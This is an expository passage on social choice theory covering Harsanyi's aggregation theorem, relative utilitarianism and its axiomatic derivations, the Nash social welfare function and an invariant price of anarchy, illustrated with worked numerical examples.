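The theorem does make the relative sizes of welfare differences meaningful, which a ranking of sure alternatives does not. The sums 30, 40 and 36 for A, B and C give the same ranking as their squares, but they imply different preferences over lotteries. On the sums, C is as good for society as a 60 percent chance of B and a 40 percent chance of A. On the squares, the chance of B would have to be about 57 percent. A society with vNM preferences is indifferent between C and such a lottery at only one probability, which determines the ratio between the welfare differences from A to C and from C to B. Gonczarowski and Segev obtain meaningful differences in the same way, by requiring that the inefficiency of a lottery equal the expected inefficiency of its outcomes.

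Within a single context, society's utility is on an interval scale once we know the weights, but nothing connects that scale with the scale in another context.

### One profile or many

A profile is a list of utility functions or preferences, one for each person. Harsanyi's theorem concerns a single profile, so the weights can change whenever anyone's preferences do. If Ann's utility for C rose from 6 to 7, society could triple her weight without violating any premise. Sen objected that a derivation of utilitarianism should determine the weights independently of the utilities that society adds up.

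Coulhon and Mongin responded by letting the profile vary. Their rules assign a social utility function to every profile of vNM utilities, and they showed that this function must be affine in the individual utilities. They assumed a strong, cardinal version of IIA, which Mongin later replaced with the version Sen had stated for utility functions. With Sen's version, a single list of weights applies to all profiles if the lotteries cover at least three outcomes, society has vNM preferences for every profile, and Pareto indifference holds. The weights are unique up to a common factor, strong Pareto makes them positive, and anonymity makes them equal.

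This seems to settle the weights, but the rule takes utility functions as inputs, so halving Bob's numbers still changes the choice from B to C. If we also require that only preferences count, the rule becomes dictatorial, by the impossibility theorem Mongin proved in the same article. His version of Harsanyi's theorem therefore moves the difficulty from choosing weights to choosing a utility function for each person.

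Mongin also identified where interpersonal comparison enters. Once society's ranking depends only on lists of utilities, requiring it to satisfy the independence axiom is equivalent to requiring it to compare people's gains and losses but not their levels. One principle, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is that society should prefer the outcome in which the worst-off person has more. It favours A, where Ann and Bob have utilities of 10 and 20, over B, where they have 0 and 40. Adding 50 to both of Ann's utilities gives 60 and 20 for A, and 50 and 40 for B, and the principle now favours B. The gains and losses between A and B haven't changed, so the principle violates independence. Mongin suggests using the theorem in this negative way, against people who accept its premises but reject its conclusion.

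Some critics call the theorem circular because its premises assume that society can compare people. The philosopher John Broome traces the assumption to completeness, which requires society to rank A against B even when A is better for Ann and B is better for Bob. Ranking them takes some view about whose gain matters more. On his account, the premises assume that such comparisons are possible, and the theorem shows that society must make them by adding up gains and losses. Mongin largely agrees but thinks the assumption comes from several premises together.

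### Is a sum of vNM utilities a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi presented the theorem as a justification of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total welfare. Sen regarded it as "primarily a representation theorem", a fact about how to describe certain preferences with numbers. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, developed Sen's objection in detail.

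The objection starts from the fact that vNM utility functions are only one way to represent a person's preferences. If every lottery's expected utility is positive, for instance, cubing these values leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. The cubed values no longer follow the expected-utility formula, but the vNM axioms do not require a measure of welfare to follow it. Mongin and Pivato give the example of someone who prefers $500 for certain to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. This person's vNM utility rises more from $0 to $500 than from $500 to $1,000. The first $500 might add more to the person's welfare than the second, or the person might just dislike risk, and we cannot infer which from the choice alone.

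The difference between welfare and vNM utility can reverse a social ranking. Suppose we could measure welfare directly, and that Ann and Bob each maximise the expected square root of their own welfare because they dislike risk. One outcome gives Ann a welfare of 100 and Bob 0, and another gives each of them 36. Total welfare is 100 in the first and 72 in the second, so a utilitarian prefers the first. The sums of the vNM utilities are 10 and 12, so a society that adds them with equal weights prefers the second. This society satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises, but it gives priority to people with less welfare and is not utilitarian.

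Harsanyi saw no use for a concept of welfare separate from vNM utility. He replied that if society's decisions weigh people's interests by their vNM utilities, then refusing to call these utilities welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". His reply does not address the view that welfare is a different quantity and that society should add that quantity instead.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) give a stronger reply in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. Their observer ranks sure outcomes by total welfare, on a scale that has nothing to do with risk. They assume only that each person's welfare and vNM utility rank sure outcomes in the same order. They then suppose that the observer's ranking can be extended to lotteries while satisfying the vNM axioms and Pareto indifference, as Harsanyi requires. Given continuity and enough variety in the possible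 combinations of welfare, they prove that the welfare scales must be vNM utility functions.

The square-root example shows why. The utilitarian observer is indifferent among the welfare pairs (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50), since each adds up to 100. By Harsanyi's theorem, some weighted sum of square roots must represent the extended ranking. Indifference between the first two pairs makes the weights equal. But the sum of square roots is 10 for each of those pairs and about 14.1 for the third, which contradicts the observer's indifference among all three, so no extension with the required properties exists.

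Anyone who thinks welfare differs from vNM utility must therefore give up either expected utility for society or the Pareto principle for lotteries. Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge serious arguments for each option. For example, if Ann's dislike of risk does not affect how well off she is, a utilitarian may see no reason to defer to it. Their result also allows the weights to differ between people.

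Greaves argues in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the dispute is mostly about words. She suggests that before decision theory, "well-being" did not refer to any one scale of differences, so Harsanyi was free to make the word precise with vNM utility. Sen believed introspection gives us a separate scale. Mongin reported in 1994 that the experimental evidence was largely unfavourable to the claim that vNM utilities match strengths of preference measured in other ways. If those other measurements are stable, they may supply the independent scale that Greaves doubts.

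One can also adopt vNM utility as an explicit ethical choice, as Karni and Weymark do. They judge that differences in vNM utility, on a common scale, are the right measure of gains and losses for social evaluation, but they don't claim that it is the only way to measure strength of preference. Anyone who restricts the evidence to preferences over lotteries needs some judgement of this kind, because such preferences do not separate attitudes to risk from the size of a benefit. Gonczarowski and Segev accept that risk attitudes will affect their number, and cite Dhillon and Mertens' argument that this is less troubling for measurement and policy discussion than for a voting rule.

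### Fair chances

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against one of the theorem's premises, that society should have vNM preferences. Segal's *Randomization and Fairness* illustrates his objection with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob. Suppose that each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it, and that society weights them equally. Giving the kidney to either patient has a social utility of 1. Tossing a coin gives each of them an expected utility of 1/2, so its social utility is also 1. The independence axiom requires this tie, because it implies that a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either. But many people would say that the toss is better, because it gives both patients a chance. If Ann's weight were slightly larger, society would strictly prefer giving her the kidney to tossing a coin.

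A defender of the axiom can treat receiving the kidney after a fair toss and receiving it without one as different outcomes. This helps only if the patients care about the difference. If both are indifferent between the two ways Ann might get the kidney, Pareto indifference requires society to be indifferent as well.

Pareto indifference also conflicts with some views about equality. In the fruit example, Ann and Bob each have the same chance of success in a lottery where they succeed or fail together as in one where exactly one of them succeeds. An egalitarian may prefer the first lottery because neither person ends up worse off than the other, but Pareto indifference forbids this preference. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries.

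Gonczarowski and Segev agree that averaging over lotteries ignores fairness, but they consider this desirable in a measure of efficiency. Their measure is meant to capture how much a group loses overall, not how the loss is divided. On this view, tossing a coin for the kidney and giving it to one patient outright can be equally efficient, even if the toss is fairer. They suggest that one could derive a separate numerical measure of unfairness from axioms in a similar way.

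## Can each person's best and worst alternatives set the weights?

Harsanyi's theorem tells a society with vNM preferences to add up its members' utilities, but not how many of Bob's points one of Ann's is worth. Relative utilitarianism settles this by giving everybody's utilities the same range. It sets each person's worst alternative to 0 and best to 1, and ranks alternatives by the sum:

| Alternative | Ann | Bob | Sum |
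|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

C comes first. Ann's original utilities span 10 points and Bob's span 20, so one of her points counts for two of his. This exchange rate, r = 2, lies between 5/3 and 5/2, the range in which C has the highest total. Halving Bob's utilities no longer changes the choice, because the rule discards everyone's original zero and unit before adding.

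Ann's 0.6 for C means that she finds C exactly as good as a lottery with a 0.6 chance of her best alternative and a 0.4 chance of her worst. Bob's 0.5 is defined the same way, so an observer can work out the whole ranking from their preferences.

Other scales also use only preferences. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, mentions one that runs from 0 to the number of levels in a person's ranking of the sure alternatives. Like counting steps of preference, this scale gives more influence to people who distinguish more alternatives. The range from 0 to 1 therefore needs a justification, and several economists have derived it from axioms.

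For Ann and Bob, each derivation comes down to the judgement that society must be indifferent between A, which is best for Ann and worst for Bob, and B, which is best for Bob and worst for Ann. Given Harsanyi's theorem, this indifference fixes r at 2. The derivations give different reasons for the indifference.

### Weakening Arrow's conditions

Dhillon and Mertens published the best-known derivation in 1999. They consider rules that turn any list of vNM preferences into a vNM preference for society and look for weaker versions of Arrow's conditions that such a rule can satisfy. Besides strong Pareto and anonymity, the derivation needs three other conditions.

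Independence of redundant alternatives takes the place of IIA. An alternative is redundant if some lottery over the others is as good for everybody. Suppose Ann and Bob could also have E, which is worth 5 to Ann and 30 to Bob on their original scales. An even chance of A or B is worth the same to each of them, so E is redundant and adds nothing to what the group can achieve. If their opinions change so that E is worth 8 to Ann and 25 to Bob, it is still redundant, because an even chance of A or C is worth just as much. Under the axiom, society's ranking of the lotteries over A, B and C must then stay the same. D, which was worth 3 to Ann and 33 to Bob in the discussion of Harsanyi's theorem, is not redundant. No lottery over A, B and C gives these utilities, so society may take account of people's opinions of D when it ranks the others.

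*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) explains how this differs from Arrow's condition. In its example, one person has utilities of 1, 0 and α for three alternatives, and another has 0, 1 and α. Arrow's condition requires society's ranking to be the same for every α between 0 and 1, even though the third alternative is nearly the worst for both people when α is close to 0 and nearly the best for both when α is close to 1. The weaker condition allows society to rank it last when α is close to 0 and first when α is close to 1, because the third alternative is redundant only when α is exactly 1/2.

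A weak monotonicity condition concerns people who start out indifferent between all the alternatives. Suppose that Ann is one of them and that society ranks x at least as high as y. If Ann then develops preferences but still finds x and y equally good, the condition requires society to keep ranking x at least as high as y.

The remaining condition is continuity. Suppose that one person's utility for one alternative gradually approaches some value while all other utilities stay the same, and that society's preferences approach a limit. Once the utility reaches that value, society must either have the limiting preferences or be indifferent among all alternatives. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that without the exception for complete indifference, the condition would conflict with Chichilnisky's impossibility theorem.

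Relative utilitarianism doesn't follow from the other conditions without continuity. Börgers and Choo note that those conditions would let a person's weight depend on how many people share that person's preferences. For example, ten people with identical preferences could count as one, with a weight of a tenth each. If an eleventh person adopts their preferences, all of their weights fall. But if the eleventh person finds x and y equally good, so do the other ten, and the lower weights don't affect how society ranks x and y. Monotonicity therefore does not exclude this rule. Continuity does, because if one of the ten changes preferences very slightly, that person's weight jumps from a tenth to 1.

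#### How the weights become equal

The proof builds on Harsanyi's theorem. For each preference profile, social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities scaled from 0 to 1. The weights are positive and, at this stage, may depend on everyone's preferences. Monotonicity and continuity then imply that each person's weight depends only on that person's own preferences.

Independence of redundant alternatives then makes the weight constant. Suppose Ann, Bob and a third person, Carol, each have a favourite that the other two rank last, and all three also rank a fourth alternative last. A fifth alternative is worth 0.2 to Ann and 0 to Bob and Carol. It is redundant because everyone finds it as good as a 20 percent chance of Ann's favourite and an 80 percent chance of the fourth alternative. It remains redundant if Ann's utility for it rises to 0.7, so society's ranking of the other four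 can't change, and neither can the weights. Ann's weight therefore doesn't depend on her utility for the fifth alternative, and the same reasoning applies to other changes in her preferences. Since her weight doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences either, it is the same for every profile. Anonymity makes it equal to Bob's and Carol's.

Peitler and Schlag point out that the theorem gives no formula when some people have identical or exactly opposite preferences. Its usual form also requires at least four alternatives, and three people whose utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. The theorem therefore does not cover Ann and Bob, two people with three alternatives, though the rule itself still applies to them.

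Brandl extends the theorem to people who disagree about how likely events are as well as how good the outcomes are. Under the resulting rule, society averages their probabilities and adds up their utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1.

### Groups within society and rates of exchange

Dhillon had also tried to do without continuity, on the ground that it has no clear ethical meaning. *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon, 1995) replaces continuity and monotonicity with an axiom called extended Pareto. Suppose a country consists of two regions, each with a collective ranking that depends only on its residents' preferences. If both regions rank one lottery at least as high as another, the country must too, and if one of them also ranks it strictly higher, so must the country. This should hold however the population is divided. A rule under which Ann's weight depends on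 what people in the other region want violates the axiom.

With anonymity and independence of redundant alternatives, the axiom was supposed to yield relative utilitarianism. The final version of the article appeared in 1998, and Börgers and Choo later gave a counterexample to one of the results its proof relies on. They report that the errors affect both the statement and the proof of the main theorem, and that they do not know whether either can be repaired. Marchant thinks the theorem may still be true, and Karni and Weymark describe the question as open.

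In their own derivation, Börgers and Choo ask what a planner's choices reveal about the importance of each person. Suppose the planner raises Bob's chance of getting his best alternative instead of his worst by 10 percentage points, and lowers Ann's chance of getting her best instead of her worst by just enough to be indifferent to the overall change, which does not matter to anybody else. If the planner adds up the original utilities, the change for Bob adds 2 points to the total, since his utilities span 20 points. Ann's span only 10, so her chance must fall by 20 percentage points to offset this. For a relative utilitarian, Ann's chance must always fall by 10 percentage points, whatever the spans of the original utilities.

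Börgers and Choo call the ratio between the two changes a marginal rate of substitution, and they impose three axioms on it:

- Separability: the rate between two people depends only on the preferences of those two.
- Invariance: the rate does not change when people change their minds only about redundant alternatives.
- Anonymity: the rule treats all people symmetrically.

Separability rules out giving more weight to people whose preferences differ greatly from everyone else's, as a planner might do to protect minorities. Invariance rules out giving less weight to people with bad taste, as a paternalist might do. Together with Pareto, the axioms imply that every rate is 1.

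Börgers and Choo's proof is simpler than that of Dhillon and Mertens, but it needs at least three people and more than six times as many alternatives as people. It also excludes some profiles, including all those in which two people have the same preferences, though the theorem covers profiles arbitrarily close to any profile in which nobody is completely indifferent. Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a possible description of how planners choose, and say the axioms' ethical appeal is irrelevant to this purpose. The theorem therefore shows which planners would weight people by their best and worst alternatives, but it doesn't show that society should.

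### Conflicts between two people

*Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad* (Segal 2000) gives another derivation, and its title states the key axiom. A dictatorship here is a division of society's stock of goods that gives everything to one person. Suppose that people care only about their own shares and that receiving nothing is worth 0 to everyone. If the whole stock is worth 50 to Ann and 200 to Bob, the two dictatorships are equally good for society only if Ann's weight is four times Bob's. In general, each person's weight must be 1 divided by their utility from the whole stock. Segal keeps people's preferences fixed and varies the quantity of goods, whereas Dhillon and Mertens keep the alternatives fixed and vary the preferences.

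A dictatorship gives one person everything, which is the best division for that person and the worst for everybody else. Treating all such divisions as equally bad is plausible when people are much alike, but less so when one of them would barely notice the gain from owning everything and the others would starve. Under the axiom, this difference can count only through how people rank lotteries.

Edi Karni's 1998 derivation also relied on a condition about conflicts between two people. It used Harsanyi's setting, in which an observer ranks outcomes without knowing which member of society he or she will be. Karni and Weymark now start from the premises of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and add only one axiom, impartiality.

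The axiom covers choices between two lotteries when Ann prefers one, Bob prefers the other, and everyone else is indifferent. The strength of Ann's preference is the difference between her utilities for the two lotteries on the scale from 0 to 1, where each utility is a probability of getting her best alternative instead of her worst. If her preference is as strong as Bob's, society must be indifferent. Ann's preference for A over B has a strength of 1, as does Bob's for B over A. Society is therefore indifferent between A and B, and the weights are equal.

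This argument uses only one profile. Mongin had claimed that equal weights could never be derived from a single profile and required conditions linking society's preferences across profiles. Karni and Weymark show that applying impartiality to each profile separately is enough. But the impartiality axiom comes close to assuming its conclusion, because its definition of equally strong preferences includes the scale from 0 to 1. Karni and Weymark adopt this scale as an ethical choice, and accept that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if they do not.

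### Choosing without ranking

Marchant's rules select a set of best alternatives and do not rank the rest. The population can vary. Under one axiom, if two groups would choose overlapping sets of alternatives, the combined group must choose exactly the alternatives that appear in both sets. Under another, a group can outweigh any other group if enough copies of its members join it.

These conditions, together with neutrality between alternatives, anonymity and Pareto, require society to add up scores but leave the scores largely undetermined. Marchant's new axiom ties the scores to preferences over lotteries. Suppose 100 people prefer x to y and y to z, and find y as good as a lottery with a 90 percent chance of x and a 10 percent chance of z. Their preference for x over y is then a tenth as strong as their preference for x over z. Ten other people have the same pattern of preferences, but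 with y best, z in the middle and x worst. They prefer y to x ten times as strongly as the 100 prefer x to y. Under the axiom, the difference in numbers exactly offsets the difference in strength, so society must choose both x and y or neither.

The result is a family of rules that maximise a sum of vNM utilities, including relative utilitarianism and the rule that gives a wider range to people who distinguish more levels. Marchant's axiom compares people whose preferences have the same shape, such as the two groups in the example. It does not determine how much someone with an evenly spaced ranking counts relative to someone who cares about a single issue, so giving everyone the same range is a further choice.

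### A rival that does not add

Yves Sprumont keeps the scale from 0 to 1 but drops the requirement that society have vNM preferences. Under relative egalitarianism, which he published in 2013, society prefers the alternative whose worst-off person has the higher score, breaking ties by comparing the next worst-off people, and so on.

In the example, the lower of the two scores is 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C, so C again comes first. But a lottery with a 10/11 chance of C and a 1/11 chance of B gives both Ann and Bob a score of 6/11, or about 0.55. Relative egalitarianism ranks this lottery above C, even though it ranks C above B. This violates the independence axiom, under which a mixture of two alternatives cannot be better than both. Relative utilitarianism ranks the lottery below C, because the lottery's scores sum to 12/11, slightly less than C's 1.1.

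The same reasoning favours tossing a coin for the kidney in Diamond's example. Relative egalitarianism therefore suits someone who accepts the common scale but wants society to care about fair chances. It's less suitable as a measure of total loss, because the worst-off person's score doesn't change when others lose, unless one of them becomes the worst-off.

### The menu or everything conceivable

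We can take each person's best and worst alternatives from the menu or from all conceivable alternatives. Peitler and Schlag derive a rule for each case by weakening either menu independence or IIA.

They call an alternative comparable to a set if each person finds it as good as some lottery over the set. The lottery can differ from person to person, unlike in the definition of redundancy, so the alternative only has to lie within each person's range of values for the set. D is comparable to A, B and C because Ann values it at 3, which is between her 0 and 10, and Bob values it at 33, which is between his 20 and 40.

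Both theorems assume strong Pareto, anonymity and vNM preferences for society. In the theorem that normalizes over the menu, society must still ignore people's preferences over infeasible alternatives, but menu independence applies only when comparable alternatives leave the menu. Society must then scale each person's utility so that their worst alternative on the menu gets 0 and their best gets 1, and add up the results. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, adding Z broke a tie between X and Y. The weaker form of menu independence permits this because Z is worse for Bob than anything else on the menu, and so is not comparable.

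The other theorem keeps menu independence in full. Society may now use preferences over infeasible alternatives, except those that are comparable to the rest. It must then normalize over all possible alternatives, which is Dhillon and Mertens's rule. Both theorems cover every profile, including those with identical or opposite preferences. Both assume at least 2n + 4 possible alternatives for n people, or eight for Ann and Bob. With fewer than 2n + 1, other rules also satisfy the axioms.

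The proof adds to the menu, for each person, an alternative that is best for that person and worst for everybody else. Peitler and Schlag call such alternatives polar. Exchanging the preferences of two people has the same effect as exchanging the names of their polar alternatives. Anonymity makes people's names irrelevant, and the other axioms imply that the names of polar alternatives are irrelevant too. Society must therefore be indifferent between the two polar alternatives, and the two people's weights must be equal. Removing the polar alternatives from the menu then doesn't affect the ranking, because they are comparable to the rest. A and B are already polar for Ann and Bob, and Segal's dictatorships are polar too.

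#### Students and adults

An example from Peitler and Schlag shows what normalization does in practice. A monopolist sells a good that costs nothing to produce. At a price of p dollars, students buy 2,000 − 50p units and adults buy 7,000 − 100p. If the monopolist may charge the two groups different prices, students pay $20 and adults pay $35. If the law requires a single price, both groups pay $30.

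The usual measure is consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. When the two groups pay different prices, students have a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250. Under a single price, students have $2,500 and adults $80,000, so the total rises from $71,250 to $82,500. Adults could then pay students between $7,500 and $18,750 and leave both groups better off than under different prices. Adults usually don't make such payments, so the students end up worse off.

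Peitler and Schlag normalize over all prices that cover the cost of production. The best case for buyers is a price of zero, which would give students a surplus of $40,000 and adults a surplus of $245,000. The worst case is a price so high that they buy nothing. On this scale, the single price lowers each student's utility from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises each adult's from 0.25 to about 0.33. If there are as many students as adults, charging them different prices is better, which reverses the ranking by consumer surplus. The single price is better only if students make up less than about 29 percent of buyers.

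Normalizing over the menu instead of all possible prices can give a different answer. The menu has only two options, so each buyer gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, and the rule becomes a majority vote. If 40 percent of the buyers are students, the menu rule favours the single price, while normalizing over all possible prices favours different prices. The range of possible prices also matters. If we leave out prices below $10, the single price wins only when students are less than about 24 percent of the buyers.

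Consumer surplus also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, as Peitler and Schlag show. Suppose one option gives Ann a unit of some good for which she would pay $3, and another gives Bob $2. Measured in dollars, Ann's option is better by 3 to 2. But if Bob values a dollar as much as two units of the good, $2 is worth four units to him, and measured in units of the good, his option is better by 4 to 1. Normalized utilities do not depend on this choice.

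### An alternative that nobody wants

Suppose now that D is worth −10 to Ann and 20 to Bob, instead of 3 and 33. Both people prefer B and C to it, and A is better for Ann and just as good for Bob. No sensible group would choose D, but its presence changes the ranking of the others:

| Alternative | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
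| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B replaces C as the best alternative. Adding D doubles the range of Ann's original utilities from 10 to 20, so each of her points counts half as much, and r falls from 2 to 1. Any alternative worth less than −2 to Ann and between 20 and 40 to Bob would also have made B the winner. If people can propose alternatives, Bob has a reason to propose something that Ann would detest.

Arrow objected to this in 1951, calling the rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because, as Gonczarowski and Segev explain, such alternatives can affect its results. The axioms that lead to relative utilitarianism don't prevent this. D is not redundant, because no lottery over A, B and C is worth as little as −10 to Ann, and it is not comparable, because it lies outside her range. The axioms let society ignore an alternative in the middle of everyone's scale, but not one so bad for somebody that it stretches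 the scale.

Gonczarowski and Segev also report Dhillon and Mertens's reply that the set of alternatives should include each person's best and worst. If that set contains everything conceivable, it already contains something at least as bad for Ann as D. D therefore falls within her range, and adding it to the menu changes nothing.

The reply makes the weights stable, but they now depend on outcomes far removed from the decision. Suppose everyone's worst conceivable outcome is some catastrophe, and A is still best for Ann and B for Bob. To get A instead of B, Ann would accept at most a 1 percent risk of the catastrophe. Bob would accept up to 4 percent to get B instead of A. Ann's utilities for A, B and C are then 1, 0.99 and 0.996, and Bob's are 0.96, 1 and 0.98. The sums are 1.96, 1.99 and 1.976, so B is best. If Ann would accept 4 percent and Bob only 1 percent, A would be best. The choice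 therefore depends on what risks of catastrophe people would accept, and few people will have a firm view about that.

### One ranking, many numbers

Accepting the axioms and agreeing on a list of alternatives does not yet give a measure of welfare. Under the theorems of Dhillon and Mertens, Börgers and Choo, and Peitler and Schlag, U, the sum of the normalized utilities, determines only how society ranks lotteries, and many other functions of U produce the same ranking.

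With n people, U can't exceed n, so n − U is a natural measure of how far an outcome falls short of that limit. We could also divide n − U by the number of alternatives, |X|, or use nⁿ − Uⁿ. All three fall as U rises, so they rank the alternatives in any one context the same way. The next table gives their values for Ann and Bob, first with A, B and C, and then with D added.

| Context | Alternative | U | n − U | (n − U)/\|X\| | nⁿ − Uⁿ |
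|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without D | A | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Without D | B | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 3 |
| Without D | C | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 2.79 |
| With D | A | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 3 |
| With D | B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| With D | C | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.175 | 2.31 |
| With D | D | 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 |

In the context with D, A is twice as inefficient as B when measured by n − U, but only about 1.7 times as inefficient when measured by nⁿ − Uⁿ. We can rule out nⁿ − Uⁿ by requiring that a lottery's inefficiency be the average of its outcomes' inefficiencies. An even chance of B and D has a U of 0.75, so its nⁿ − Uⁿ is about 3.44, whereas the average of the values for B and D, 1.75 and 4, is about 2.88.

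Both n − U and (n − U)/|X| meet this requirement, but they can rank choices from different contexts differently. By n − U, choosing A when D is available is a worse failure (1) than choosing C when D is unavailable (0.9). Dividing by the number of alternatives reverses the order, with 0.25 for A and 0.30 for C.

Neither formula gives the best alternative a loss of zero. Without D, no lottery does better than C, but C has a loss of 0.9 by n − U because Ann and Bob cannot both have their favourites. Subtracting the smallest loss in each context gives C a loss of 0 and A and B a loss of 0.1 each. This also leaves the ranking unchanged. However, A's loss is 11 percent larger than C's by n − U, while after the subtraction the ratio of the two losses is infinite. All these formulas are compatible with the axioms for relative utilitarianism, because those axioms restrict only society's preferences,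 not the size of a loss.

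## What becomes possible if a reference outcome, bundle or price is given?

Relative utilitarianism sets each person's zero at their worst alternative, which is why D, an alternative nobody wanted, could put B ahead of C. Suppose instead that Ann and Bob know what will happen if they choose nothing. This outcome, R, is worth −10 to Ann and 0 to Bob on their original scales, and no alternative is worse than R for either of them. We can replace every utility with a gain over R. If we add a constant to all of either person's utilities, their utility for R changes by the same amount and their gains stay the same, so R fixes both zeros.

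R does not fix the units:

| Alternative | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 400 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 50 | 400 |
| C | 16 | 30 | 46 | 480 |

If we halve Bob's utilities, the sums become 30, 30 and 31, and C replaces B at the top. The products also halve, to 200, 200 and 240, so C stays on top. C's product is still 1.2 times A's, but the difference between them falls from 80 to 40. Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number multiplies every product by that number, which cancels when we divide one product by another. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control*, Shilov, Elokda and colleagues (2025) prove that when people's scales are unrelated, these ratios are the only meaningful quantities that ordinary arithmetic can extract from the products.

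### The Nash social welfare function

Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura made this product the basis of a social welfare function in 1979. The function is named after John Nash, whose theory of bargaining recommends the agreement with the highest product of gains over the outcome without one. Kaneko and Nakamura instead measure gains from a reference outcome that everybody considers among the worst imaginable, such as everyone dying.

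The axioms are Pareto, anonymity, continuity and a weaker form of pairwise IIA. The social ranking of two lotteries may depend only on people's preferences over mixtures of those two lotteries and the worst outcome. It also must not depend on the names of the alternatives.

The extra outcome is enough to avoid the impossibility for lottery preferences. Rescaling preserves only the order of two utilities, but with a third utility, it also preserves the ratio of two gains. On every scale, Ann's gain from A is 1.25 times her gain from C, and Bob's gain from A is two thirds of his gain from C. Society can weigh these ratios against each other.

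A two-person argument shows why it must do so by multiplying. Suppose one outcome gives Ann a gain of 1 and Bob a gain of 2, and another gives Ann 2 and Bob 1. Society is indifferent between them because the names of people and outcomes don't matter. It must stay indifferent if we change the units by multiplying Ann's gains by 10 and Bob's by 20. The first outcome then becomes B, with gains of 10 and 40, and the second becomes A, with gains of 20 and 20. The same reasoning works for any other factors, so only the product can matter.

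D, which was worth −10 to Ann and 20 to Bob, is no worse than R for either person. The gains from A, B and C are the same here whether or not D is available.

If we drop anonymity, people can have different exponents in the product. Shilov and colleagues apply this to farmers who hold rights to different amounts of water. The reference is no water, and each farmer's gain is proportional to the water received. Nobody knows how much a unit of water is worth to each farmer, but these unknown values multiply the product by the same factor for every allocation, so they don't affect which allocation has the highest product. If the exponents are the farmers' rights, the product is highest when each farmer's share of the water equals their share of the rights.

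#### A ranking without a number

Kaneko and Nakamura's axioms determine only how society ranks outcomes. The square root of the product gives the same ranking, and changes of unit don't affect its ratios either. But C is 20 percent better than A on the product and only about 10 percent better on its square root. The ratio therefore measures welfare only after someone has chosen one of these functions, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either one.

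The product also conflicts with the lottery axioms. An even chance of A or B gives Ann an expected gain of 15 and Bob 30. The product of these gains is 450, so society prefers the gamble to both A and B, which violates independence. Averaging the products of the two outcomes avoids this and gives 400. But E, the redundant alternative worth 15 to Ann and 30 to Bob, has a product of 450 even though both people are indifferent between E and the gamble, so averaging violates Pareto indifference. By Harsanyi's theorem, any function that satisfies both independence and Pareto indifference on all lotteries must be a weighted sum, so no transformation of the product can satisfy both. Gonczarowski and Segev's requirement that the inefficiency of a lottery equal the average inefficiency of its outcomes is therefore incompatible with this approach.

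Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects to the ranking itself, because a barely perceptible change for someone very badly off can outweigh enormous changes for others. Suppose the best outcome gives Ann and Bob a gain of 1,000 each on their own scales. Society can either leave Ann at 0.01 and Bob at 1,000, or raise Ann to 0.03 and lower Bob to 400. The products are 10 and 12, so it chooses the second. For Ann, the change is worth an extra 0.002 percent chance of her best outcome instead of her worst, while Bob loses the equivalent of a 60 percent chance of his. One can reply that we may not compare Ann's chances with Bob's unless their scales are comparable. Anyone who finds the result absurd has evidently made that comparison.

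#### Choosing the reference

The choice of reference strongly affects the ratios. If R were a catastrophe worth −990 to Ann and −1,980 to Bob, the gains from A would be 1,000 and 2,000, and those from C would be 996 and 2,010. C's product would be only 0.1 percent higher than A's, instead of 20 percent. Moving from A to C would reduce Ann's gain by 0.4 percent and increase Bob's by 0.5 percent, so the ranking would depend on their attitudes to tiny risks of catastrophe, as it does under relative utilitarianism over all conceivable outcomes.

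A reference close to the actual alternatives avoids this, but someone has to choose it. Gonczarowski and Segev instead derive the reference from each context. They use the point of minimal expectations, which gives each person the utility of their worst lottery on the Pareto frontier.

### An invariant price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the best result a group could achieve with its worst equilibrium, where an equilibrium is an outcome in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The 4/3 ratio for selfish drivers is an example. This measure relies on a common unit and a natural zero. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *Invariant Price of Anarchy* what should replace it when these are missing.

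They want the ratio to stay the same if a constant is added to anyone's costs or if anyone's costs are multiplied by a positive number, since neither change affects how people behave. The usual ratio changes when a constant is added, even if everybody measures costs in minutes. Suppose that all drivers must use a 10-minute access road before they reach the two roads in Roughgarden and Tardos's example. Their choices stay the same, but the average travel times rise from 1 and 0.75 minutes to 11 and 10.75, and the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.02.

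The remedy is to measure savings from a reservation cost, the cost at which a person would stay at home. Suppose drivers would stay at home if the trip took 3 minutes on the two roads alone, or 13 minutes including the access road. In both cases the average saving is 2 minutes under selfish routing and 2.25 minutes at the optimum, a ratio of 1.125. The ratio therefore doesn't change when a constant is added to everyone's costs, including their reservation costs. If people's savings are multiplied instead of added, it also doesn't change when one person's costs are measured in a different unit.

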